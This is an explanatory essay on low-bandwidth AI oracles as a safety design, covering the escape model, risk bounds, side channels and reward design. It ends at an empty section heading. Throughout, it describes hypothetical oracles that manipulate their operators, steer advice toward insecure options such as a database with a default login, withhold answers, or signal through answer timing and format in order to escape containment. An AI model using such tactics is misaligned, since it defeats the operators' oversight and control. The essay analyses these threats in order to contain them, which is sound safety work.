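# Low-bandwidth oracles as toy models of safe question answering by superintelligent AI

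## What a low-bandwidth oracle is and why theorists study it

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an artificial intelligence that is permitted to affect the world only through its answers to questions. People read the answers and decide for themselves what to do. A low-bandwidth oracle must also pick each answer from a short list that its operators fixed in advance, such as forty company names or just "yes" and "no". "Bandwidth" refers to how much information an answer can carry, measured in bits. One bit is a choice between two options, and an answer from a list of *m* can carry log₂(*m*) bits, so a list of 32 allows five.

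The oracle is hypothetical, and theorists usually assume it is far more intelligent than any person. They study it because they can argue for its safety from two things its designers control, the list of answers it may choose from and the reward for answering, without first showing that its motives are good.

### The oracle proposal and the sealed box

The wiki entry *Oracle AI*, on the discussion site LessWrong, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. People kept arriving at the idea independently, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, replied to them in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He addressed the argument they usually began with, that a superintelligence built only to answer questions would need no goals, let alone good ones.

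He replied that answering questions is itself a goal, and a demanding one. To answer a hard question, a system must decide what to find out, which lines of thought to pursue and which of a vast number of possible answers to give. Nearly all of those answers are wrong, and whatever steers the system to the few right ones functions as a goal, whether or not anyone calls it one. He thought people overlook this because they imagine the machine by analogy with themselves. Someone who glances at a watch and says "half past seven" doesn't notice the wanting or the skill involved. A goal of answering well also leads to further goals. More computing power would improve the answers, so, in the wiki's example, an unrestricted oracle might turn all the matter outside its box into computing hardware and kill everyone in the process.

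This informal argument makes a good case that any oracle worth consulting runs a powerful search internally. It does not show that the search extends to what readers will do once they have the answer, but the later formal work assumes this.

The next proposal in the standard conversation is to seal the AI in a box, so that nothing gets out except what it tells its operators. Yudkowsky doubted that the box would hold, because a superintelligence might find a way out that its builders had not thought to block. He also did not think the builders could simply give the AI a goal of having no effect except through its answers. A spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on everything around it, so every action would violate that goal, and the goal could not help the AI choose between actions. His main objection was that even if the box held, the AI could still talk to its operators,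 and "human beings are not secure systems."

Yudkowsky had some evidence for this from the AI-box experiments, which he recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). He played a confined AI and tried to talk another person into releasing him. The other person had resolved beforehand not to, and would win money by holding out. Yudkowsky won the first two games, for stakes of $10 and $20. He then played three more against people who had offered thousands of dollars, won one, lost two and stopped. Both sides had agreed to keep the conversations secret. Five games with no transcripts are weak evidence for any success rate, and the opponents were volunteers. But the games show that a human has sometimes overcome another person's firm resolution through conversation alone, which is nearly enough to make the case against the sealed box.

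Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published the first long academic treatment of oracles, *Thinking inside the box*, in *Minds and Machines* in 2012. They criticised each of the available methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act, but would still be potentially dangerous.

Five years later, Stuart Armstrong returned to the problem with a co-author and a much narrower aim. In the short paper *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017, revised 2018), Armstrong and O'Rourke asked what they could guarantee about an oracle in a model simple enough to draw, rather than surveying methods of control. They assumed that the AI could affect the world only through its answers. A sufficiently knowledgeable oracle could still use those answers to gain more control, through means such as social manipulation, a pretence of benevolence, bribery or blackmail.

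An oracle could also bring about its release more subtly, without ever raising the subject. Suppose that a power company asks how to cut losses on its grid, and the oracle recommends a control scheme that works well but that only the oracle can maintain. Every sentence of the answer may be true. A year later the company connects the oracle to the grid because it no longer has a better choice. An operator watching for pleading and threats would have found nothing to object to, and an engineer inspecting the box would have found it intact.

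### The escape model

Armstrong and O'Rourke model the oracle as an agent, meaning a system that chooses whichever action has the highest expected reward. The reward is a number that depends on what happens. An agent in this sense need not be conscious or have feelings, so a chess program that picks the move with the best expected score is also an agent.

An episode is the period from the question to the reward. When it ends, the operators shut the oracle down or reset it, and the next question starts a new episode. Armstrong and O'Rourke represent the episode as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent making choices. It has a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each, and a rule for where each action leads, which depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier history. Their example, which follows, is about as small as such a process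 can be.

1. A person has just asked a question, and the oracle is in the starting state.
2. The oracle chooses one output from the set {*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*}.
3. If it chooses any of the outputs *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, the episode ends in the ordinary way and the oracle collects whatever reward that answer earns.
4. If it chooses *e*, the answer leads, by some route that the model leaves blank, to the oracle's release, and the oracle collects the highest reward possible.

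"Escape" here therefore means any result of an answer that frees the oracle and gives it the top reward, whether by persuading a guard or through a control scheme for a power grid.

Suppose *R* is the reward. By assumption, *R*(*e*) is greater than *R*(*o*ᵢ) for every ordinary output *o*ᵢ. The oracle picks the output with the highest reward, so it picks *e*. For example, if the reward is 0.9 for a perfect honest answer and 1 for escape, the oracle escapes. Raising the reward for honesty to 0.99 changes nothing, because we assume that escape has a higher reward than every alternative, however high the designers set the reward for honest answers.

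The published model is deterministic, and adding chance shows how much its result depends on the assumption of unlimited ability. Suppose an attempt at manipulation succeeds with probability *p*, and the oracle receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the reward for an honest answer is 0.9, manipulation has a higher expected reward only when *p* is above 0.9. An oracle that is bad at manipulation would therefore answer honestly, but an arbitrarily intelligent one can find an answer for which *p* is close to 1 if such an answer exists, and the model assumes that one does.

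The result rests on three premises: the oracle can give an escaping output *e*, it can recognise *e*, and *e* earns more reward than any other output. A safe design has to make one of these false. Making the oracle unable to recognise *e* would limit its intelligence so much that there would be no point in asking it questions. The counterfactual oracle, the paper's other design, removes the third premise by rewarding the oracle only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. The low-bandwidth oracle removes the first. Its operators draw up a permitted list *L* = {*l*₁, …, *l*ₘ} that leaves out *e*, and the oracle must choose from *L*. The design does not change the oracle's preference for *e*.

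This safety argument is unusual because it holds whatever the oracle's intentions. The drawback is that the operators must find questions with short lists of possible answers that are harmless but still useful. Armstrong evidently thought this was the harder part. In a 2019 post, *Contest*, he described low-bandwidth and counterfactual oracles as two of the safest designs and offered $1,000 for good questions to ask them.

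### Why assume the worst

The model is a limiting case, like a frictionless plane in mechanics. It takes the oracle's ability and its wish to get out to an extreme, assuming an arbitrarily intelligent machine that is certain to have a winning manipulation ready. No one expects to meet such a machine, but the assumption lets theorists study what the list, the reward and the order of events guarantee by themselves.

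Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that they chose the extreme case partly out of ignorance. Nobody knew how powerful AI systems would become, how easily they could manipulate a reader through their answers, or what precautions people would take, so any realistic middle estimate would have been a guess. They also argue that solving the most difficult case gives assurance in the easier ones, since a list that holds against an oracle of unlimited skill will also hold against a less skilled one.

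In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris later separated several reasons for worst-case thinking that people tend to run together. One is the reason just given, which he compares to how cryptographers design a cipher as though an eavesdropper read every message. They know that usually nobody is listening, but a cipher that withstands the eavesdropper also works in every milder situation, and the reverse may not hold. A commenter on the post added a more practical reason, which is that the worst case is often far easier to reason about than a realistic one, and the only simpler assumption is that the problem never comes up.

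Another of Shlegeris's reasons, that one should sometimes expect the worst because something is looking for it, applies more strongly to the oracle. If exactly one of a million possible messages would lead a reader to release the oracle, and the oracle chose its message at random, the chance of release would be one in a million, which most people would accept. But an oracle that wants to get out and can tell the messages apart will send that one every time. The operators therefore need a list with no harmful answers on it, however rare such answers are among all possible answers. Shlegeris says this reasoning fails where nothing is searching for the flaw. The training process that produces an AI, for example, isn't trying to harm anybody, so the rarity of bad outcomes does count there.

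The wiki essay *Unbounded analysis* defends unrealistic models like this one with an example from the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching through every legal continuation. No computer could run it, and another 47 years passed before a machine beat the world champion. But after Shannon, people knew what a chess program had to do, which Poe had not known.

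The essay also describes how such models go wrong. The theorist can simplify away the confusing part of the problem, or hide it in a symbol that nobody knows how to compute. Either mistake makes the paper suspiciously easy to write. The low-bandwidth oracle can be criticized on these grounds. Its safety follows immediately from the premise that *L* contains no escaping answer, but the model gives no procedure for establishing that premise. The definition of *L* therefore still contains much of the original difficulty of judging what a superintelligence could do with a given message. But the model does reduce that difficulty, because the operators only have to examine *m* answers that they wrote themselves, rather than foresee everything a superintelligence might write.

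A more serious weakness is the inference that a solution for hard cases also works for easy ones. This holds only for the quantities that the model sets to their worst values, and it sets several others to their best. The model assumes that the box has no leaks. In practice even the delay before an answer could carry a message, so an oracle that controls its own timing can send more messages than the list of permitted answers allows. The model also assumes that the question is sensible and that the users read the answer, act on it as planned and do nothing foolish with it afterwards. The oracle's motives are only partly bad, since it pursues the reward that its designers wrote and, in the low-bandwidth design, cares only about the current episode. Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution therefore doesn't cover an oracle of ordinary ability in a leaky box with a careless owner, although that case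 is in most respects easier than the one they solved. It also doesn't cover an answer that does great damage without the oracle escaping, because the model counts only escape.

### One question, two answers

The most extreme low-bandwidth oracle answers a single question with "yes" or "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke call this oracle safe because they think it highly unlikely that either word would lead to its release. A person can make that judgement by considering each word in turn, but nobody could do so for every possible page of text.

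An earlier version of the idea appears in Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), which imagines asking a hostile superintelligence, called a genie, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. An automatic filter could discard everything except a valid proof, but a valid proof can still contain a threat or a trick encoded in the way it is written, which would reach anyone who read it. Christiano's next version therefore shows the proof to nobody. The filter reports only whether the genie succeeded, and the operators reward or punish it accordingly. The genie then controls only one bit, so the operators can consider everything it might do with that bit.

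*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* extends the scheme to every problem in NP, the class of yes/no questions for which a "yes" has a certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, if the question is whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, a correct colouring is the certificate. The AI gives its certificate to a checking program, which passes on one bit and destroys the rest.

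A "yes" that passes the checker is more reliable than a "yes" from Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle. If the checker is sound, the "yes" is true regardless of the AI's goals. A "no" means only that no valid certificate arrived, and the AI may have withheld one. Without a checker, either answer is only as reliable as the oracle's incentive to be right. But requiring a checker limits the oracle to a narrow range of questions. *Relevant limited AI*, a wiki essay that considers an oracle restricted to reporting which theorems are provable, acknowledges that people might be able to contain it but notes that nobody has stated a plan for using it to get humanity out of danger.

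Even a short word can be unsafe, depending on what its readers will do when they see it. If the operators ask whether it would be safe to connect the oracle to the internet, and plan to act on the reply, then "yes" is the escaping output *e*, and one bit is enough to deliver it. With only two possible words, the operators can at least settle how they would respond to each before they ask.

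## Choosing the permitted answers and counting what they allow

The low-bandwidth design is only as good as its permitted list *L*, and Armstrong and O'Rourke give two ways to build one. The operators can vet every answer and admit only those they know or strongly suspect to be safe, or they can estimate *K*, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and allow any shorter message.

### Vetting each answer or limiting its length

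To vet an answer, the operators have to think through who would read it, what those people would do next, and whether any of that could lead to the oracle's release. They have to do this again for each new question, since a "yes" that is harmless in reply to one question may free the oracle in reply to another. They also need to know the possible answers in advance, which is easy if the question is which of forty companies will grow fastest, but impossible if they want a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved.

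Vetting takes longer as the list of permitted answers grows. At a minute per answer, one person could vet 32 answers in about half an hour and 1,024 in 17 hours, but 2²⁰ answers (slightly more than a million) would take two years of nonstop work.

The oracle's freedom is limited by the number of answers on the list, not by their length. The operators could write 32 plans of a hundred pages each and ask the oracle to pick one, and its reply would still carry only five bits. It could not hide a message in the wording, because the operators wrote the plans. But it might notice a flaw in one plan that they had missed, and it would pick that plan if the flaw suited its purposes. Longer answers are therefore harder to vet, even though they give the oracle no more choice.

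Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the length limit for an oracle that should be able to express general answers, where the operators cannot write the answers themselves. The operators then need to know less about the question but far more about the readers. To be sure that *K* is at least six bits, for example, they would have to know that none of the 63 messages of five bits or fewer, including the empty one, could do harm. Finding a dangerous message shows that *K* is no greater than that message's length, but failing to find one does not show that *K* is large, especially when the searchers are much less clever than the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer no procedure for estimating *K*, and they accept that operators who are unsure of it may have to settle for a much smaller list than they would like.

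*K* also may not be a single number. Five binary digits could stand for a letter of the alphabet or for one of those hundred-page plans, depending on the code. And if a "yes" would get the oracle connected to the internet, the shortest dangerous message is one bit long. So *K* depends on the question, the code and the readers as well as on the message, and the operators have to reconsider it for each new question.

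A very tight length limit still prevents the oracle from composing an argument, but a hundred words is too loose. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words, each word carries ten bits, so a hundred words carry a thousand. That allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible replies, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and nobody could be confident that none of them would persuade a reader to do something foolish.

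### Silence, timing and format

With either method, the operators need to count every output that someone outside could tell apart from the others, including outputs they did not think of as answers.

Silence is the most obvious of these. When Armstrong and O'Rourke define which questions are good ones, they include a blank answer in *L* for the case where the oracle produces no output. A yes/no oracle that may also stay silent has three options, or about 1.6 bits. The operators have to vet silence as they vet "yes" and "no", by asking what they would do if they got it. They might conclude that the machine was too weak and give it more computing power, or they might drop some of the restrictions on its answers. An oracle that wanted either result would then have a reason to stay silent. A crash or a garbled reply raises the same problem, and a simple program at the output can handle both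 by turning anything that is not on the list into the blank answer.

An oracle can also convey information by choosing when to answer. If a yes/no oracle can reply at any second within a ten-minute period, it has 600 times and two words to choose from. Counting silence, it has 1,201 possible outputs, or slightly more than ten bits. If a computer records the arrival time to the nearest millisecond, the oracle has about 1.2 million outputs, or roughly twenty bits. Christiano closed this channel in his scheme for questioning a hostile genie. His filter accepts messages only during the first ten minutes and always reports the result after exactly ten minutes, so the only drawback is the wait.

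The form of the answer can matter even more than its timing. An oracle that names the best of forty companies has 40 options, or 5.3 bits. If the operators also ask for its confidence as a probability to three decimal places, each company can be paired with 1,001 numbers, which makes 40,040 options, or about 15 bits. If they ask it to rank all forty companies, there are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders, or 159 bits. All of these requests would seem modest to someone who measured bandwidth by the amount of text on the screen.

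Spelling and punctuation add options too. An oracle that types its own answer can choose between "yes", "Yes" and "YES", and can add a space at the end. The operators can avoid this by having the oracle send only a number from 1 to *m*, which a separate program replaces with their own copy of the corresponding answer.

All these counts are for one question in one episode. A series of answers multiplies the number of possible messages and needs separate treatment.

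### A bound on what the oracle can do

Once the operators have an honest count of the outputs, a short piece of arithmetic limits how much harm the oracle can do by choosing among them. Suppose there are *m* possible answers, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a disaster follows if the oracle gives answer *i*. Let *p* be the mean of these probabilities:

*p* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ) / *m*

The probabilities therefore add up to *mp*. None of them is negative, so none can exceed this sum, and the most dangerous answer on the list leads to disaster with probability at most *mp*.

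The mean is the risk that the operators would run if they ignored the oracle and picked one of the *m* answers on the list uniformly at random. A superintelligence that wants a disaster can be at most *m* times as dangerous as this random choice. Each additional bit doubles *m*, so it at most doubles the risk.

| Mean risk, *p* | Number of answers, *m* | Bits | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
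| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,024 | 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,048,576 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |

With two answers and a mean risk of one in a million, the oracle can raise the probability of disaster to at most two in a million. With 1,024 answers, the limit is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if the disaster is the end of civilization. With 2²⁰ answers, *mp* is about 1.05, and since no probability can exceed 1, the bound no longer rules anything out. A list that long could include one answer that is certain to cause disaster, and a hostile oracle would choose it every time.

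The last row of the table has only two answers, but the list is still dangerous. One answer might lead to disaster with probability 0.8 and the other with probability zero. A hostile oracle would choose the first, doubling the risk from the average of 0.4 to 0.8. The answers must therefore be safe on average as well as few. The shorter the list, the less the oracle can raise the risk above that average.

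The derivation assumes nothing about the oracle's intelligence, so the risk cannot exceed *mp* however clever the oracle is. A dull oracle trying to cause a disaster would choose more or less at random and produce a risk near *p*. A cleverer one would come closer to *mp*.

One might object that the operators' probabilities are not the ones that matter, because the oracle knows things they don't. Suppose the operators believe that "yes" and "no" each have a 0.4 chance of causing a disaster. Neither answer is worse on their figures, but the oracle may know which one would actually be disastrous. If the circumstances that make "yes" disastrous never overlap with those that make "no" disastrous, there is a 0.8 chance that one of the two answers would cause a disaster, and an oracle that knew the circumstances would always give that answer.

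Even so, the risk does not exceed *mp*. The oracle can cause a disaster only if at least one answer on the list would cause one, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the answers' separate probabilities (the union bound). The limit therefore holds even if the oracle knows everything about the world, as long as the operators' figure for *p* is right.

This also settles an objection from chaos theory, which a reader raised in a discussion of how to use an untrustworthy oracle. Small causes can have enormous effects, so an oracle with perfect foresight might start a war with one harmless-looking word, through a chain of events no human could follow. Suppose the chance of a war within ten years is 1 percent after "yes" and 1 percent after "no". An oracle that could foresee both futures could raise the chance to 2 percent at most, by giving whichever word led to a war. That would be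 terrible, but the oracle could not make a war certain, because in at least 98 percent of cases neither word would lead to one.

The main difficulty is now estimating *p*. No operators will have records of a million similar consultations to show that the mean risk is one in a million, so they will have to argue for the figure. People can often judge what would follow from a random answer, so the risk from one is easier to argue about than the risk from whatever a superintelligence might think of, which they can't judge. But *p* should be the risk from a random answer that its readers believe came from the oracle. People will act more boldly on the word of an oracle they believe to be infallible than on the throw of a die, so the oracle's intelligence can still raise the risk through its reputation.

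### When insecure options are common

A more ambitious proposal led to a dispute about what happens when *p* is high. In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) imagined an oracle that is very good at finding solutions but may choose among them for its own purposes. He wanted to get long answers from it, such as machine designs or computer programs, and proposed a random filter that would leave it very few acceptable ones to choose from. He assumed that dangerous solutions are much rarer than acceptable ones, reasoning that a plan has to be very carefully made to do the requested job and also secretly help an AI take over the world.

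The writer Gwern objected, in a comment on Fischer's post, that this gets the proportions wrong. There are many more ways for a computer system to be insecure than to be secure, and a system becomes secure only when people work to make it so. In his example, a laboratory asks an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan involves heavy computing on rented servers, and the staff check it dozens of times without finding anything suspicious before they run it. The next day they learn that strangers have copied the oracle and are passing it around the internet, because the plan included a database and nobody had changed its default password.

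The oracle in this version of the story does not want to escape. It knew about the password problem but did not mention it, because it had nothing to do with curing cancer. Gwern then supposed that the oracle slightly wants to get out and can make exactly one choice between two options without anyone noticing. It uses that choice to pick the database. MongoDB and PostgreSQL are both respectable products that would do the job, but in Gwern's telling MongoDB came with a default login and PostgreSQL did not. The oracle recommends MongoDB every time, gives true reasons for preferring it, and is almost certain to get out.

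This is consistent with the bound. If the risk is close to 1 with one database and close to zero with the other, the mean is about 0.5, and the bound is twice that, or about 1. The oracle could therefore make the disaster nearly certain without exceeding the bound, as it does in Gwern's story. His example is an extreme version of the last row of the table, where the average answer was already dangerous before the oracle chose one.

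Another reader replied that Gwern's oracle has much more than one bit of choice in the sense that matters for the proposal, and Fischer agreed. When the filter leaves two acceptable plans, the oracle can choose either plan or decline to answer, but it cannot change whichever detail it likes. Suppose a plan contains a thousand decisions, each between two options. An oracle that can pick any one of those decisions and settle it either way has 2,000 possibilities, or about 11 bits. Gwern's oracle made an important choice, and it would need those extra bits to be sure of getting an important one.

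Suppose that half of all acceptable plans use the insecure database, and that the filter leaves two plans at random. Both are secure a quarter of the time, and then the oracle cannot choose an insecure one. The rest of the time it can, so it can raise the risk of an insecure plan from 0.5 to 0.75. An oracle that could set the database directly could raise it to 1. If 40 percent of plans are insecure, the oracle choosing between two plans can raise the risk from 0.4 to 0.64. This is below the limit of 0.8 because sometimes both plans are insecure, and the oracle needs only one.

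The reply corrects Gwern's accounting, but a risk of 0.75 is still not reassuring. The reply also depends on chance deciding which options remain, as it does in Fischer's proposal. The operators of an ordinary low-bandwidth oracle write the list of permitted answers themselves. If they ask which database to use and permit "MongoDB" and "PostgreSQL", they have given the oracle exactly the choice that Gwern described, and that choice is only one bit. They are quite likely to ask questions like this, since people consult experts about decisions that matter.

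Gwern's first story, in which the oracle is neutral, is harder to answer by counting bits. If most acceptable plans are insecure, the laboratory is in danger even if it picks one at random. Christiano had noticed the same problem with his own scheme, which he designed to leave the genie no influence over which solution came out. He pointed out that removing this influence would not help if nearly every solution were disastrous, for example if almost all cures for cancer also wiped out humanity. With only one possible answer, *m* is 1 and the highest possible risk is *p*, which may still be high.

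In such cases the operators have to reduce *p* itself. Fischer suggested ordinary precautions, such as keeping the oracle's computer off the internet and carrying out the plan on a different machine. He thought these would be fairly easy because they only have to stop accidents and human hackers. Gwern answered that people would once have been less keen to connect language models to the internet, but then did it anyway. Fischer conceded that his proposal did not address that. A precaution lowers *p* only if the operators take it, so an estimate of *p* is partly a prediction about their own behaviour.

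### Answers that cannot free the oracle but can still do harm

Gwern's examples both ended in the oracle's escape, the only disaster the formal model includes. But acting on an answer may still do terrible harm even if the answer cannot free the oracle.

Suppose a government is considering a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Its scientists believe there is a 0.4 chance that the project would disrupt the monsoon and cause a famine. The government asks a yes/no oracle whether to go ahead, and intends to follow its answer. Neither answer would bring the oracle closer to release. If the chance of escape is one in a million after either answer, the bound limits the risk of escape to one in 500,000, so the question is very safe by the standard of the escape model.

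The same arithmetic applies when "disaster" means famine. The risk of famine from the project is 0.4 if the oracle says "yes" and zero if it says "no". The mean is 0.2, so with two answers the bound is 0.4, which the oracle can reach by always saying "yes". Operators who use the bound therefore have to decide which outcomes to count. If they count only escapes, the bound may be very small for a question whose answer could kill millions of people.

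Armstrong used a broader standard in *Contest*, where a good question had to get information out of the oracle "without increasing risk". Applying this standard means comparing the risk with what it would have been if nobody had asked, so the same question with the same two answers can be prudent for one government but reckless for another. If the government would have cancelled the project without an oracle, asking the question can raise the risk of famine from zero to 0.4. If it would have gone ahead anyway, asking cannot make things worse, and an oracle that answered truthfully could prevent the famine by saying "no" whenever the project was going to fail.

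Harm can also come from people other than the ones who asked. If the question is whether there is a cheap way to make a certain weapon, everyone who hears a "yes" learns that the method is worth looking for. Even if the operators don't intend to act on the answer, they have to consider these other people when they vet the list, or else make sure that nobody else learns the answer.

Operators could test whether a list is safe whatever the oracle's motives by asking whether they would let an enemy choose from it. A foundation might have 32 research proposals that have all passed a safety review, and enough money for one. An enemy's choice would waste a grant, while a well-motivated superintelligence might pick the proposal that leads to the most important discovery of the decade. The five bits are valuable to the foundation even though it could tolerate any of the 32 answers. The government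 in the other example could not let an enemy choose, because one of its two answers might cause a famine. It could reasonably consult the oracle only if the reward gave it grounds to expect a truthful answer, since the list provides none.

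## Writing a reward that makes the oracle useful within one episode

The list gives the oracle no reason to answer truthfully, so the operators have to write a reward that is highest when the oracle tells them what they want to know.

### The list and the reward together define the question

Armstrong and O'Rourke treat a question to an oracle as having two parts, the list of permitted answers and the reward. If operators give the oracle only the names of five companies, they could be asking which is most likely to go bankrupt or which has the most employees. The question becomes definite only when the operators decide how the reward will depend on the answer and on what happens in the world before the episode ends.

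Their example is the question of which company's stock will perform best over the next week. The oracle names a company *o* from the list *L*, the operators act on the answer, and at the end of the week they rank the companies by how much their stock rose. If |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the rank of the one that the oracle chose, with 1 for the best, the reward is:

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1)

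For a list of five companies, this gives:

| Rank of the chosen stock | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5 − 1) / 4 | 1 |
| 2 | (5 − 2) / 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | (5 − 3) / 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (5 − 4) / 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | (5 − 5) / 4 | 0 |

The formula keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the list is. Doubling every reward wouldn't change the oracle's answer, but changing the relative spacing between the rewards for different ranks could, because even a very intelligent oracle will be unsure about next week and will choose the answer with the highest expected reward.

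Suppose one of the five companies is waiting for a court ruling. It has a 0.4 chance of winning, which would make its stock the best of the week. If it loses, its stock will be the worst, and three other companies are equally likely to come first. The fifth company is a utility that is certain to come second. The oracle's expected reward is 0.4 for naming the company in court and 0.75 for naming the utility, so it names the utility, even though the utility has no chance of being the best stock.

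Operators who want the company most likely to come first should set the reward to 1 for first place and 0 for any other. The oracle would then name the company in court, since each of the other three has only a 0.2 chance of coming first. Most investors would instead want the stock with the highest average return, and for them the reward should be the percentage gain. The list stays the same, but the oracle answers a different question under each reward. The published formula favours a stock that reliably finishes near the top, which is not quite what the question's wording seems to mean.

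The same thing happens with a list of two words. An entrant in Armstrong's contest for good oracle questions, *Contest*, proposed asking whether an earthquake of a given size would strike a given area within a given time. The operators first choose a threshold probability *p*. If the oracle says "no" or stays silent, it gets nothing. If it says "yes", it gets 1/*p* − 1 if the earthquake happens and −1 if it doesn't. An oracle that puts the probability of an earthquake at *q* therefore expects this reward for saying "yes":

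*q*(1/*p* − 1) − (1 − *q*) = *q*/*p* − 1

The expected reward for saying "yes" is positive only when the oracle's probability of a disaster, *q*, is greater than the threshold, *p*. With a threshold of 0.2, a correct warning earns 4 and a false alarm loses 1. If the oracle puts the probability at 0.3, the expected reward for "yes" is 0.5, so it gives the warning. At a probability of 0.1 the expected reward is −0.5, so it says "no". "Yes" therefore means "more than 20 percent likely", and a city could set the threshold to suit the cost of an evacuation. The entrant chose natural disasters because the oracle's answer could not cause one.

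The operators can send the oracle the formula along with the list. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what its operators wanted without being told, so the operators could ask for things they can recognise but not define. In one of his sample entries for *Contest*, Armstrong asks which of his friends will surprise him most in the next fortnight. He would decide the answer at the end of the fortnight, so the oracle would have to predict what he would count as a surprise.

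### Comparing the oracle's choice with a random one

Unlike stocks, research projects have no public record of how they all performed, so a foundation that funds only the project an oracle predicts will go best will have nothing to compare it with at the end. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that the foundation also fund a second project, picked at random from the list of candidates, and reward the oracle according to how much better its own choice does. In the version in *Contest*, the list has a million AI safety projects, and the oracle gets its reward if, after a year, the judges think that its team did better than the random one.

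In theory, the foundation needs to compare the oracle's choice with only one random rival. Suppose the oracle's choice would come *r*th if the foundation funded all *m* projects and ranked the results. Of the *m* − 1 possible rivals, *m* − *r* are worse, so the oracle's choice beats a random rival with probability (*m* − *r*) / (*m* − 1), which matches the stock formula. Funding two projects therefore gives the oracle the same expected reward as funding all million and ranking them.

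With a list that long, the reward hardly distinguishes between the best projects. The best one beats its rival every time, and the thousandth best does so 99.9 percent of the time. The toy model's oracle would still choose the best, because it maximises expected reward exactly. A system that had to learn from actual comparisons would need thousands of them to notice the difference, and each comparison takes a year.

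The oracle's choice also depends on whether the foundation rewards a win or the size of the win. Suppose the judges score projects out of 100 and a typical rival gets 5. A speculative project has a 10 percent chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores nothing, while a solid one always scores 8. If the oracle is rewarded for winning, it picks the solid project, which beats the typical rival every time. If it is rewarded for the margin, it picks the speculative project, which has an average margin of 5 points compared with 3 for the solid one. A foundation that hopes for breakthroughs should reward the margin and expect most of the oracle's recommendations to fail.

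Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the judges' idea of better performance to be entirely subjective. This lets people ask about almost anything, but the oracle will choose whatever the judges will like at the end of the year. Another contest entry proposed that an oracle pick the passage in an AI safety proposal that most deserved further thought. A team would study the passage for perhaps three months and then rate its own progress. The entrant admitted that this would reward apparent rather than real insight, and Armstrong replied that the problem would remain until somebody could measure actual insight.

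This is less dangerous when the oracle can only choose from a short list, because it cannot write a flattering progress report itself, although it can choose the team that will write one. The operators can also hide its choice from the judges. In an entry that asked for the most overlooked comment on a discussion forum, the judges would score the oracle's pick alongside a few random comments without knowing which was which.

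### What people proposed to ask

Armstrong's prizes included $350 for the best question to ask a low-bandwidth oracle and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. After reading the early entries, he added that entrants had to decide how long the episode would last and how the operators would calculate the reward by the end of it. The oracle would run only once per episode.

These conditions rule out some questions that seem ideal for a short list. One entrant wanted to ask which molecule was the first on Earth to copy itself, and thought a laboratory could easily check the answer. Armstrong referred the entrant to the new rule. A laboratory might show that a molecule can copy itself, but would struggle to show that no other molecule did so earlier. Without that evidence, the operators cannot reward the right answer over a merely plausible one.

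In June 2020, Armstrong announced the results in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Two entrants, who posted as Wei_Dai and William_S, shared the low-bandwidth prize.

William_S proposed using the oracle to criticise plans for building a safe AI. People would first list lines of thought about what might be wrong with a plan. The oracle would pick one, and the people would pick another at random. They would spend a fixed period thinking about both, then decide which had been more useful. The oracle would get its reward if they preferred its suggestion. This applies the research-funding design to the researchers' own attention. It works with a very short list, and the worst answer on that list wastes some time or leaves a flaw undiscovered.

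Wei_Dai's winning idea was to have the oracle predict where the police could find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or in preparation. The answer would be a location on Earth and a kind of place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. The police would search there and, if they found enough evidence, search the suspects more thoroughly. The oracle's reward would depend on the seriousness of the crime they uncovered. Wei_Dai described the result as a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to prevent threats to human survival.

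This is a lot of bandwidth for a low-bandwidth oracle. Dividing the world's land into ten-metre squares gives about 1.5 trillion locations, and with ten kinds of place to look in each, the oracle has 15 trillion possible answers, or about 44 bits. Even if a random answer had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe, the bound *mp* would be 15, which gives no assurance of safety. The operators would have to rely on the form of the answers instead. Each answer only sends the police to a place, so they would have to argue that no search of any place on Earth could lead to disaster. They could cut the list to 32 districts, or five bits, but the police would then have to search a whole district.

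In another entry, the oracle would name the location and type of the most serious bug in a piece of software, and experts would look there and assess what they found. With 10,000 lines of code and four types of bug to choose from, there are 40,000 possible answers, or about 15 bits.

In the bug entry and both winning entries, the oracle points people to something they already have access to. They could have examined any line of code or any basement themselves, but not all of them. Once they look in the right place, they can usually recognise what they have found, so the operators can calculate a reward soon afterwards. This suggests that a few bits are most valuable where searching is hard and checking is easy. The lists tend to grow because the oracle saves people more work when it picks from more places.

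In a more general entry, "Consequentialist", people would write a list of possible actions, carry out the one the oracle chose, and later reward it based on how good a group of judges thought the consequences were. A commenter pointed out that this could go badly wrong if a hostile AI were about to emerge elsewhere and one of the listed actions would stop it. The oracle might recommend a different action, because the hostile AI could take over the reward and set it to the maximum. Operators who promise a reward at the end of the episode therefore also have to consider who will control it by then.

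### Why the reward has to end with the episode

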